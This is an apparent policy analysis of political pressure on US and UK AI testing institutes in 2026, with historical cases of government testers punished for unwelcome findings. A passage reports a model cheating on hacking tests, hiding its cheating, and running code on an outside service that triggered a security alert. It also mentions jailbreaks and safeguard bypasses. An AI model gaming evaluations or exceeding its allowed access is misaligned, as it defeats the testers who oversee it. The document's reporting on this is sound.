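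Ordinary turnover is a more plausible explanation for Fall's departure than for Burns's. David Sacks, the president's main adviser on AI, had stepped down in March. By mid-June, another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, and Cairncross's head of policy were preparing to leave. Fall's job may also have shrunk. PYMNTS reported that the White House did not name the institute among the agencies developing Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. The institute had little part in this project and could no longer publish freely, both ordinary reasons for a director to leave.

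The case that a test result led to his resignation is weaker. The institute was already under the publication halt, so a new public report on an American model is an unlikely cause. A result circulated inside government could have annoyed somebody, but no public account of his resignation mentions one.

### The lawsuit over the testing framework

In August the White House met Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller firms to review a draft of the new framework for testing models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework, and that only the companies that might take part would know the details.

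Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the suit on 3 September, along with allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption. The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration still declined to produce key documents. It refused in a letter from Cairncross's office.

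The publication halt applied to a testing framework rather than a test result. Officials who only wanted to suppress a damaging report about one model would have had little need to hide the rules for testing every model. Security is a reasonable argument for hiding them, since detailed test procedures might help a developer prepare its model for the tests or show attackers what the government can't detect. But secrecy also makes favouritism harder to see, because outsiders who don't know the rules can't tell whether officials applied them equally. The Brennan Center notes that some AI developers gave large sums to Trump or to projects connected with him while they lobbied for exemptions from regulation.

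### The move towards the White House

In October Trump gave the government's most senior AI post, head of a new Super Intelligence Force, to his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers and religious organisations, among others.

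About a week later, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a story from The Information that three senior officials from the institute would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. The three officials' names were not public. A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the institute's leaders closer to where the White House makes AI decisions.

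A senior Commerce official gave The Information a more flattering account, saying that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the institute six months earlier. Commerce was losing control of the institute and had an obvious reason to describe the loss as its own idea. Still, six months before the story was mid-April, around the time of Burns's removal and well before the June order. If the date is right, no test result from the summer can have started the White House's involvement, though one could have deepened it.

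The informal reporting to a White House office that the Associated Press revealed in November may be a weaker form of the October plan or a separate arrangement covering more people. The two former officials who described it in the AP story, carried by ABC News, asked for anonymity to avoid repercussions for people still at the institute. They evidently thought the administration might punish staff over a leak, which suggests a fearful mood there but isn't evidence that test results would bring reprisals.

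The critics in that story worried that officials could alter or mute the institute's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. An institute that reports to the White House may have both more influence over decisions and less freedom to tell the public when those decisions are wrong. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the institute. It pointed instead to the new force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his council of science and technology advisers. Sacks had joined that council after he stepped down in March.

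### The UK institute in 2026

The UK institute had a much better year at home. The government's October package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab as well as the extra £120 million for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The Cabinet Office announced that when Jade Leung became vice-chair, the government also made her security adviser to its AI Taskforce, so she kept a formal role advising ministers. The prime minister's office published the warning letter from the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, the day after they wrote it.

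The AI Security Institute also kept publishing on sensitive subjects. Its website compares the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with those of the best closed models. In that comparison, two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. American officials reportedly worried about similar information, but the British government evidently thought the institute could publish it safely. The institute also published a study in the journal *Science* of how AI models persuade people. The narrower remit that Kyle announced in February 2025 therefore did not end all of its work on subjects with obvious political uses.

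None of this proves that British ministers would tolerate a finding that hurt them. In their letter, the directors warned about AI in general and supported the argument the prime minister was already making. The comparison of open and closed models did not identify any failure by a British minister or firm. A better test would be a report that a system the government had bought was unsafe, or that a minister had misled Parliament about the risks of one. The institute may have avoided such reports out of caution, or it may have had no occasion to write one.

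The institute faces a different problem at home, where people increasingly want more from it. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) described it in October as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. It depends on firms to lend it their models voluntarily, and they could become less willing to cooperate if a minister asked it to act more like a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it should rely less on early access to models. They want it to help build a British industry of AI testers and do more research on problems such as how to identify and trace AI agents. Firms could then do less harm to the institute by withholding a model, but politicians would have to give it a wider mandate, which they could also take away.

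The most serious pressure came from Washington. On 22 September, Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York. Kelly reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Two days later, Politico revealed that Cairncross's office had asked the two companies to hold back new models from British testers, and that the UK institute had temporarily lost its early access as a result. According to Stan, a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The White House wanted time to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

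The conflict with Anthropic can't fully explain this request, because the request also applied to OpenAI. The security reason is plausible, since a model that finds new software flaws gives an advantage to whoever uses it first, and the US government would want to fix its own systems before allies got the model. The American official's claim that this had been the policy for every new frontier model is less convincing, since the UK institute had received Mythos and Fable before their release. US agencies may have tested those models even earlier, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

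The restriction seems unlikely to have been a reprisal for a British finding. There is no mention of one, and the White House dropped the restriction in October without any reported concession from London. The Straits Times treated the reversal as part of a softer American line on AI safety, since Trump's new task force had told developers two days earlier that they must report security incidents involving their models. A government that wanted to punish the UK institute for a report would probably have asked for something in return or kept the restriction for longer than 17 days.

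### The case for a hidden finding

The best argument that a finding led to the American events is that outsiders would not know about it, particularly since the publication halt. If the US institute had told officials something alarming about Mythos in May, and someone in the White House had decided to keep it from the public, the visible events could have looked much as they did, with a broad halt, a vague explanation and a director who left without giving a reason.

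A single hidden test result could have caused these events, but it isn't the most likely cause, because Cairncross's White House office was involved in so many of them. Cairncross helped to order the publication halt, and the three officials from the institute were to report partly to him. His office also asked the firms to withhold their models from British testers and refused to give Protect Democracy the documents it wanted. Those last two actions did not target the US institute, but they make sense if Cairncross wanted to control who learns what about the most capable models, and when. That motive would also explain the halt and the transfer, whatever the institute had found. Burns's history at Anthropic, rather than this motive, explains his removal.

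The institute was harmed in either case. The White House appears to have removed a director because of where he used to work, and officials stopped most of the institute's public reports. Nobody has produced evidence that ties either action, or Fall's departure, to a specific test result. It could still emerge, because members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The most useful evidence would be a draft report on Mythos or Fable from May or early June and the messages officials sent one another after reading it.

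## Earlier government test results that were punished, and some that were not

In 1953, the Commerce Secretary forced out the director of NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, because its scientists had tested a battery additive and found that it did not work. This is the closest precedent for a reprisal against the US AI testing institute, which is part of NIST and answers to the same department. The case is also much better documented than the events of 2026, because the Senate held hearings on it and the Bureau kept its letters.

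### The battery additive AD-X2

In 1947 a Californian businessman, Jess Ritchie, began selling AD-X2, a car battery powder made mostly of Epsom salt and Glauber's salt. He claimed that it could double or triple a battery's life, according to APS News' *In AD-X2 Controversy, Allen Astin and APS Defend Federal Science* (2024). Car batteries often fail because hard crystals of lead sulphate build up on their plates, and AD-X2 was one of many supposed cures. The National Bureau of Standards had studied such additives for years and had told the public in 1931 that they did not improve batteries.

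Ritchie insisted that his product was different, so the Bureau tested it repeatedly. NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*, a chapter of the agency's official history, describes the most careful of these tests, in 1952. Allen Astin, the Bureau's new director, agreed to use a procedure Ritchie had supplied, with some changes. The Bureau put AD-X2 in half the batteries, chosen at random, and only Astin knew which ones. Afterwards, a panel that included Ritchie's own people inspected plates from five treated and five untreated batteries and could not tell the two groups apart.

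Ritchie rejected the result because of a disagreement about when to replace some of the acid with water. Senate committee staff who supported him then arranged for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to run its own tests, and in December 1952 the committee presented the results as proof that AD-X2 worked. But MIT had used very dilute acid, which only a flat or nearly flat battery contains. The Bureau could reproduce only one of MIT's eight findings, that treated cells gave off smaller bubbles, which made no difference to a battery in normal use. Martin (2025), a historian of science, explains that so many customers believed in the powder because the instructions also told them to clean the battery's posts, top it up and charge it slowly, which was likely to improve a weak battery without any powder.

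The Bureau's publications hurt Ritchie's business. His sales fell from $75,000 in the first quarter of 1951 to $40,000 in the last. He got his distributors to write to their senators, and 28 senators and one congressman contacted the Bureau in the second half of that year. While Truman was president, the Bureau spent a lot of time responding to this pressure but suffered nothing worse.

Eisenhower took office in January 1953. His Commerce Secretary, Sinclair Weeks, had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. In February, when the Post Office began returning Ritchie's mail marked as fraudulent, Weeks helped get the order suspended within three days. On 4 March his assistant secretary, Craig Sheaffer, told the Bureau to stop giving out information about battery additives, and on 24 March he asked for Astin's resignation. Weeks told senators a week later that the Bureau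 had not been objective enough, because it had ignored "the play of the market place".

Astin would very probably have kept his job without the finding. Sheaffer recommended the dismissal after investigating the AD-X2 affair, and no previous administration had asked a director of the Bureau to resign. Weeks had removed 1,330 other people to save money, and Physics Today reported in May 1953 that he and his associates had told journalists that Astin would have gone even without the dispute. But the magazine also said that Weeks's public statement was almost entirely about AD-X2.

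### Why Astin got his job back

Weeks seems to have expected the dismissal to cause no more fuss than any other change of personnel. But on the morning he testified, about 300 newspapers carried a column by Drew Pearson blaming the dismissal on political influence. Scientific societies protested, and nearly 400 Bureau staff threatened to leave, according to Schooley's *Allen V. Astin*.

The government could not easily do without them. NIST's *Divestiture and Reaffirmation, 1950-1957* records that 80% of the Bureau's budget in fiscal year 1952 came from the military. Its staff were developing guided missiles and proximity fuzes, which set off a shell when it gets near its target. The head of this work warned that the weapons divisions could become useless in less than a year if their people accepted offers from industry.

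Weeks had also promised the Senate an expert review of the Bureau, and he wanted the National Academy of Sciences to examine its work on AD-X2. The academy's president, Detlev Bronk, refused to organise this unless Astin stayed for the time being. Weeks gave in on 17 April, the day before the resignation was to take effect, and in August he announced that Astin would keep the job permanently.

Astin kept his job for reasons other than being right about the batteries. The academy's committee endorsed the Bureau's work on AD-X2, but its report came on 30 October, more than two months after Weeks's announcement. In the Senate hearings, Astin failed to persuade the sceptical members that laboratory tests were better evidence than thousands of satisfied customers. Martin calls the outcome a political and institutional victory, not a factual one. He also thinks things might have gone differently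 under another director. Astin was mild and kept his politics to himself, whereas his predecessor, Edward Condon, was an outspoken liberal who had left in 1951 under pressure from Congress.

The reprisal partly succeeded. In April 1953 Sheaffer extended his ban to all the National Bureau of Standards' technical reports on battery additives, and staff stored the copies in an attic. As far as NIST can determine, nobody ever lifted the ban. The Bureau completed its long *Report on Battery Additives* (1953) that month, but NIST's director did not approve it for public release until 2015, though the restriction may have been routine for internal reports. The Post Office cancelled its fraud order, the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its complaint against Ritchie in 1956, and the Bureau eventually stopped testing commercial products.

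The Bureau's loss of 2,000 weapons staff to the armed forces in September 1953 was probably not a punishment, though it looks like a much heavier one. The committee that recommended the transfer thought the weapons work had grown too large and was harming the Bureau's other programmes. It wanted the Bureau to do more basic science, and the Bureau welcomed its report.

The dismissal had made Astin a hero, so Weeks had to reverse it. He apparently did not have to lift the publication ban, which attracted much less attention. Sheaffer had said the ban was temporary while the department studied the matter, just as officials in 2026 described the US institute's publication halt as a pause.

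### The back-pain guideline

The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) was a small federal body that studied which medical treatments work and published advice for doctors. In late 1994 it issued a guideline on acute low back pain. The agency's summary, AHCPR (1995), recommended simple remedies such as ordinary painkillers and mild exercise, because nine in ten patients would recover within a month. It estimated that following this advice could save up to $5 billion a year. Much of that money would otherwise have gone to people who treat back pain.

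The guideline also advised against treating acute pain with spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae. Spine specialists attacked the guideline, and the device maker Medtronic sued unsuccessfully to stop its release, according to Meier in *New Effort Reopens a Medical Minefield*. In Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*, Richard Deyo, a researcher who helped write the guideline, describes a well-organised campaign of letters to Congress. An association of back surgeons tried to get the agency's funding removed, according to a history of the agency quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*.

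The House voted to do so in 1995, but the agency survived with a smaller budget. Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Undergoes Reconstructive Surgery* reported that Congress had cut the budget in half, which is probably an exaggeration. In April 1996 the agency stopped producing guidelines. Its administrator explained that the agency had consulted the people who used them, and did not mention Congress as a reason.

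The surgeons' motive is clear, but the votes belonged to Congress, where Republicans had just won control of the House and wanted a smaller government. The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR* quotes an account of a House Budget Committee "hit list" of 140 programmes that included the agency. The list also named the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. Congress closed that office the same year, even though it had not written the guideline, but kept the agency that had.

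The agency might well have lost money even if it had never studied back pain. A general budget cut does less to explain why the guidelines ended, because it would not have singled out the work that had angered the surgeons. The back pain guideline probably contributed to the cut and was probably the main reason the agency stopped issuing guidelines.

Caution did not protect the agency for long. By 2012 it was called the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. According to Lin (2013), it distanced itself from a recommendation against routine breast screening for women under 50, and repeatedly delayed another that told doctors to stop using a common test for prostate cancer. In July 2012, a House subcommittee singled out its budget for elimination. The Senate did not take up the bill, and the agency survived again.

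### Road safety staff in 2025

In February 2025 Elon Musk's cost-cutting team cut jobs at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which investigates dangerous cars. The agency lost some of its few staff who understood self-driving technology. It had opened investigations into deadly crashes of cars made by Musk's company, Tesla (Fortune, 2025). *Musk’s cost-cutting team is laying off workers at the auto safety agency* (Condon, 2025) reported that Musk had also accused the agency of holding back progress on self-driving technology.

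The motive could hardly be clearer, but the evidence that anybody acted on it is weak, for much the same reason as at NIST that winter. Musk's team was removing probationary workers across the whole government. The team that oversaw automated vehicles had about seven members, and Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency* reports that several of them were at risk because they were new to the government.

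NHTSA lost 4% of its staff after growing by 30% under Biden, and said it was continuing its investigations of Tesla, according to Autobody News' *NHTSA Cuts Workforce While Maintaining Tesla Investigations*. The cuts also affected people whose work had nothing to do with Tesla. *Don't Throw Auto Safety in Reverse*, a critical statement by safety campaigners, lists impaired-driving researchers among those who lost their jobs, along with several people from the office that investigates defects.

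The new members of the automation team would probably have lost their jobs even if the agency had never investigated Tesla. Musk had an obvious conflict of interest, and he may have been pleased with the result. The job losses would look much more like retaliation if there were evidence that officials exempted other probationary staff with rare skills but refused to exempt the automation engineers.

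### Intelligence officials in 2025

The National Intelligence Council writes assessments for the US government, drawing on all its intelligence agencies. In spring 2025 it found no coordination between Venezuela's government and the gang Tren de Aragua. President Trump had justified deporting Venezuelans under the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law, by claiming that the two were working together. The government released the assessment in response to a public records request. About a week later Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. AP's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025) noted that each had more than 25 years' experience in intelligence.

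Gabbard's office said she dismissed the two for opposing Trump. It gave no examples, according to the fuller version of the AP story carried by WOKV, a Florida radio station. The office described the firings as part of an effort to end the "politicization" of intelligence, in a statement reported by Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025).

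Timing alone would be poor evidence, but leaked emails also suggest that Gabbard's acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had asked analysts to "rethink" the assessment. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request* cautions that officials can have legitimate reasons to ask for a new assessment. Even so, the emails show that people close to Gabbard knew about this finding and disliked it before she fired anybody.

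The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* repeats another explanation from Fox News, which linked Collins to Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. In 2020, Morell signed a public letter that cast doubt on a story damaging to Joe Biden's son. This link could explain why Gabbard disliked Collins, but not why she also fired his deputy. The assessment explains both dismissals, so it is the more likely cause, though nobody in the administration has admitted it as openly as Weeks did in 1953. In August 2025, the president himself removed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day it published weak jobs figures.

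### Unwelcome results that brought little or no punishment

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of how often commercial face recognition algorithms made mistakes with people of different sexes, ages and origins. The rate at which an algorithm wrongly matched two different people often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. NIST announced that most of the algorithms showed such differences. The study could have made NIST many enemies, because it identified the developers and dealt with racial bias, a subject on which Trump's second administration later changed NIST's instructions to outside researchers.

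No reprisal for the study is known. Trump was president when NIST published it, and its title page names his Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross. NIST still listed the study on its website in 2026.

The industry's reaction may explain why. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents makers of this technology, complained that some people had drawn misleading conclusions from the study. But it embraced the study and argued that the most important result was how much better the software performed across racial groups than the press had suggested. The industry had reason to defend the tests, because developers had submitted their algorithms voluntarily, some had done very well, and an attack on NIST would have made those good results worthless.

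The Bureau's earlier dispute over Aquella, a waterproof paint, ended more mildly than the one over AD-X2. In late 1945 the Bureau's director wrote to two magazines to correct articles that had exaggerated the paint's test results, and more than 20,000 people who asked for information received copies of his letter. Georgia's governor complained on behalf of people who hoped to sell the paint. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace then withdrew the letter, and the Bureau sent out a summary of the results instead. This was a small reprisal against publication, but NIST concludes that it did no lasting harm.

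The Bureau also tested a machine that its inventor, Joseph Newman, said produced more energy than it consumed. A federal court had asked for the test, and in 1986 the Bureau found that the machine did not. Newman did not get his patent, but there is no sign that the Bureau was punished for the result. A politician who wanted to punish it would have had to explain why it should have refused the court's request.

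The UK institute's May 2024 report that four unnamed AI models had weak safeguards brought no known reprisal either, even though a new government took office two months later.

### What the punished cases have in common

| Case | Whom the result hurt | Named company or politician? | Public? | Cost to the testers | Did it last? | Evidence that the result was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
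| AD-X2, 1953 | One manufacturer | A company | Yes | Loss of the director; publication ban | Director: no. Ban: apparently yes | Very strong |
| Back-pain guideline, 1995–96 | Spine surgeons and device makers | No | Yes | Smaller budget; end of guidelines | Guidelines: yes. Budget: unclear | Mixed for the budget, good for the guidelines |
| Road safety cuts, 2025 | Carmakers, including Tesla | A company | Yes | Loss of specialist staff | Unclear | Weak |
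| Venezuela assessment, 2025 | The president | A politician's claims | Yes, after a records request | Two dismissals | No known reversal | Fairly strong |
| Aquella paint, 1946 | One manufacturer | A company | Yes | Withdrawal of a letter | No lasting harm | Strong |
| Energy machine, 1986 | One inventor | An inventor | Yes | None known | – | – |
| Face recognition, 2019 | Many software developers | Companies | Yes | None known | – | – |
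| UK tests of four AI models, 2024 | AI firms | No | Yes | None known | – | – |

Publicity and naming cannot on their own explain why some results were punished and others were not. All eight results became public, and NIST named the face recognition developers without any known consequences. How the losses were distributed seems to matter more. Ritchie's whole business depended on one powder, and he had nothing to lose by attacking the Bureau. The spine surgeons shared a single interest and already had an association to defend it. The face recognition firms were competitors, and the same report hurt some of them and helped others.

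Someone angry about being hurt by a test result also needs a person in power who is willing to act. Ritchie lobbied Congress for a year and a half without getting anybody fired, then succeeded within weeks of finding a sympathetic Commerce Secretary, though the Bureau's conclusion about his powder had not changed. Nobody had to lobby Trump in the Venezuelan case, because the assessment contradicted his own claim and undermined a policy he was carrying out.

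The four most serious setbacks also came soon after power changed hands. Weeks forced out Astin two months after Eisenhower's inauguration, and the House voted against AHCPR in the first year of its new Republican majority. Both 2025 cases came within four months of Trump's return to office. New leaders have less reason to defend institutions they inherited, but they also cut budgets and replace people for reasons unrelated to any finding. The months after a change of government are therefore probably when a testing body is most at risk and when retaliation is hardest to prove.

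### Why famous cases exaggerate the danger

Half of the unwelcome results in the table led to serious trouble, but the share among all unwelcome results is probably lower, because hardly anybody writes about a test that annoyed a manufacturer who then did nothing. Historians and journalists write about AD-X2 because a minister fired a respected scientist over it.

Suppose government testers produce 1,000 unwelcome results and politicians punish the testers for ten of them. All ten make the news, but only ten of the other 990 are interesting enough to be remembered. A researcher who collects every well-known case will find 20, half of them punished, and could easily put the risk at 50% when it is 1%. A researcher who looks only for reprisals will find the ten punished cases and none of the unpunished ones.

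A better estimate would cover everything one agency had tested and what happened after each unwelcome result. The AD-X2 affair allows a rough estimate of this kind. Physics Today reported that the Bureau had tested about 100 commercial battery additives over 25 years. The Bureau thought poorly of such additives as a class, but only one of them is known to have led to a director losing his job.

One in a hundred is not a reliable rate either. Most of the other sellers were small operators without political allies in Washington, and the Bureau usually avoided naming brands. A frontier AI firm has far more money and political access than any of those sellers had. The calculation also covers only battery additives, an arbitrary category chosen because AD-X2 was one. Counting everything the Bureau tested would give a much lower rate.

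The same bias makes it harder to identify causes. All the results in the table, punished or not, were public, because outsiders seldom hear about any other kind. The table therefore can't show whether publication brings reprisals. For the same reason, the importance of a change of government is only a plausible guess until someone checks how many unwelcome results new governments have ignored.

A list of famous cases also understates some kinds of political pressure. Some reprisals never become known, and some testers avoid trouble by delaying a result or dropping a subject, as the health research agency did with its advice on prostate tests. Dismissals of agency heads are difficult to hide, so such a list almost certainly makes them look more common than they are. It may well miss most of the delays and quiet instructions not to publish.

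## Findings against domestic AI companies

An institute that tests a company's model can find four kinds of fault. The model may have a dangerous capability, its safeguards may fail, or the model may act against its developer's intentions, for example by cheating on a task and hiding that it cheated. The developer may also have broken a commitment, such as a promise to test a model before releasing it.

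### What each kind of finding threatens

A finding that a model has a dangerous capability does the company the least harm, because the capability is also a selling point. Anthropic called Mythos "strikingly capable" when it announced the model in April 2026, and *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reports that some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. The UK institute then reported that the model was a "step up" over earlier ones, which if anything supported Anthropic's claim. OpenAI opened its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra by saying it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and released the model the same day. Such a finding hurts sales mainly if a government intervenes. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners because the US government had asked it to.

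Failed safeguards embarrass a company more than findings that don't involve a defect, though the company can usually fix the particular weakness within weeks. The fix can also make the product worse. Anthropic admitted in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a filter it added after a safeguard problem in June blocked more harmless coding requests.

When models have acted against their developers' intentions, the companies have so far suffered little beyond some damage to their reputations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK institute found no confirmed case of the model sabotaging AI safety research. But the model tried to cheat in 12% of samples in the institute's hacking tests, compared with 15% for its predecessor. In one impossible task, it ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert in the institute's own systems. A company could lose government contracts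 over a worse result, since few agencies would want a model that hides what it is doing.

A finding that a company broke a commitment is the hardest for it to repair, because the fault lies with its managers and a software update won't fix it. Such a finding would be most damaging during a share offering, when investors rely on what the company has told them and could later use the finding in court. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares in August 2026 (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Neither institute seems to have published a finding of this kind, probably because they test models and seldom see how a company makes its decisions.

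The table gives a rough judgement of the harm from each finding if no government overreacts to it.

| Finding | Sales | Share offering | Government contracts | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Little harm | May help | May help | Mixed |
| Failed safeguards | Some harm | Some harm | Some harm | Some harm, usually brief |
| Behaviour against the developer's intentions | Little harm so far | Harm if severe | Serious harm if severe | Some harm |
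| Broken commitment | Little harm | Serious harm | Serious harm if the promise was to the government | Lasting harm |

### From a harmed company to a punished tester

A finding against a domestic AI company will probably bring reprisals only if it harms the company, the company has access to politicians, the politicians side with the company, and they blame the tester. All four conditions were met in the case of AD-X2, a battery additive. After the National Bureau of Standards found against it, the seller lobbied until the Commerce Secretary forced out the bureau's head.

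The US government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 is the best recent test of these premises, because the two sides fought in public and partly in court.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the department be able to use them for anything it considered lawful. When the talks failed, he designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label previously used for companies such as Huawei, according to The Record's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's frontier cybersecurity AI models*. The designation lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Claude, but a judge blocked that order in March. OpenAI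 made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's punishment.

The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising the government, and wrote that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company. In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, made under a different rule. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge replied that the law doesn't treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation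 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The dispute began over contract terms, not a test result. If Lin is right, officials in this administration are willing to punish a critic when they have the means, which should worry testers too. But Anthropic had refused a demand from the Defense Secretary and defended its refusal in public, which is more provocative than an institute privately reporting a flaw.

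### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Amazon's researchers then found a way to get Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Axios reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem on Thursday 11 June. At 5:21 p.m. the next day, Anthropic received an order to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the models, including that of its foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

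According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as those in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, and it chose the expert, Katie Moussouris, who said publicly that Amazon's technique was ordinary defensive work. But CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also described the capabilities in Amazon's report as not cutting-edge, and more than 100 security professionals signed a letter warning that the controls could do more harm than good. The government imposed no comparable controls on the other models.

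The first premise, that a finding harms the company, therefore needs qualifying, because almost all of the harm to Anthropic came from the government's reaction rather than the flaw itself. Anthropic lost its best products for almost three weeks. At the time, Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the company's valuation at $965 billion and noted that open hostility with the administration could obstruct its share offering.

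That reaction seems to have depended partly on which company made the model. An administration official told Axios that everybody had called Anthropic "a bad actor", and that those who had wanted to give it a chance now felt it had "screwed" them. Officials also had reasons unrelated to any grudge, since Mythos was unusually good at hacking and they believed Anthropic had brushed off Amazon's report. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem, and Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

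The second premise, access to politicians, is true of nearly every frontier firm. Jassy could reach the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, by phone, and the government acted the next day. Even Anthropic had powerful contacts. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, arranged to meet its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April, and Transformer reported that she and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company to restore access to its models.

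The US institute had far less influence than any of these people. Anthropic said that the US government and the UK institute had both tested Fable's safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of harmful requests. Transformer reported that the US institute's own tests hardly affected the decision. Axios reported that its director, Chris Fall, was holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick discussed access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit. A company facing ruin has little reason to attack testers whom nobody in power is listening to, and would do better to complain about Amazon or negotiate with Lutnick.

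### Favoured and disfavoured firms

A firm is favoured if officials with power over testers want it to do well, and disfavoured if they are in conflict with it. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is the clearest example of a favoured firm. According to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, in 2025 the White House directed the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, to put Grok on its list of approved AI products. This was after Musk and Trump had fallen out, so xAI evidently remained favoured despite their quarrel.

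The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) described a classified review in November 2024 in which the National Security Agency found security problems in Grok that other models, including Claude, did not have. The Pentagon's responsible AI team sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. A GSA team told senior officials that Grok tended to comply with unsafe requests when it ran without extra protections.

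In February 2026 the Pentagon nevertheless agreed to use Grok in classified systems. A Pentagon spokesman praised xAI as one of America's "national champion" AI companies. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth in March to ask whether he had required xAI to fix the problems, and noted that the company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

The third premise held for xAI, because officials sided with the company against their own experts. They may have had a practical reason as well as a political one, since xAI had accepted the terms on military use that Anthropic refused. But the fourth premise, that officials blame the tester, seems not to have held. The Pentagon's head of responsible AI, Matthew Johnson, stepped down in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. The Journal's sources said he left in frustration and did not suggest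 that anyone had pushed him out. Nobody has reported that the NSA or GSA reviewers suffered for their findings. The GSA kept Grok off a platform where federal employees try out AI models, although officials there had orders to put xAI's logo on the platform.

An agency risks less by ignoring a finding than by punishing the person who made it. A dismissal might make the news, and an agency that ignores the finding can still claim, as the GSA did, that it evaluates every model rigorously. This works best while the finding stays inside the government. The reviewers would have been in more danger of reprisal if they had published their results, or if Congress had used them to stop the contract.

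Officials treated the companies very differently. Grok went into classified systems even though three agencies had concerns about it, while Fable went offline after a single company, Amazon, reported a borderline problem. The treatment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 fell somewhere between the two. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for it in every round of testing, which appears worse than anything Amazon found in Fable, yet OpenAI released the model widely on 9 July after a delay. The comparison is not entirely fair, because OpenAI had shown the government its plans beforehand, accepted a limited release and worked to fix the reported jailbreaks. The institute's testers also had inside information that ordinary attackers would lack.

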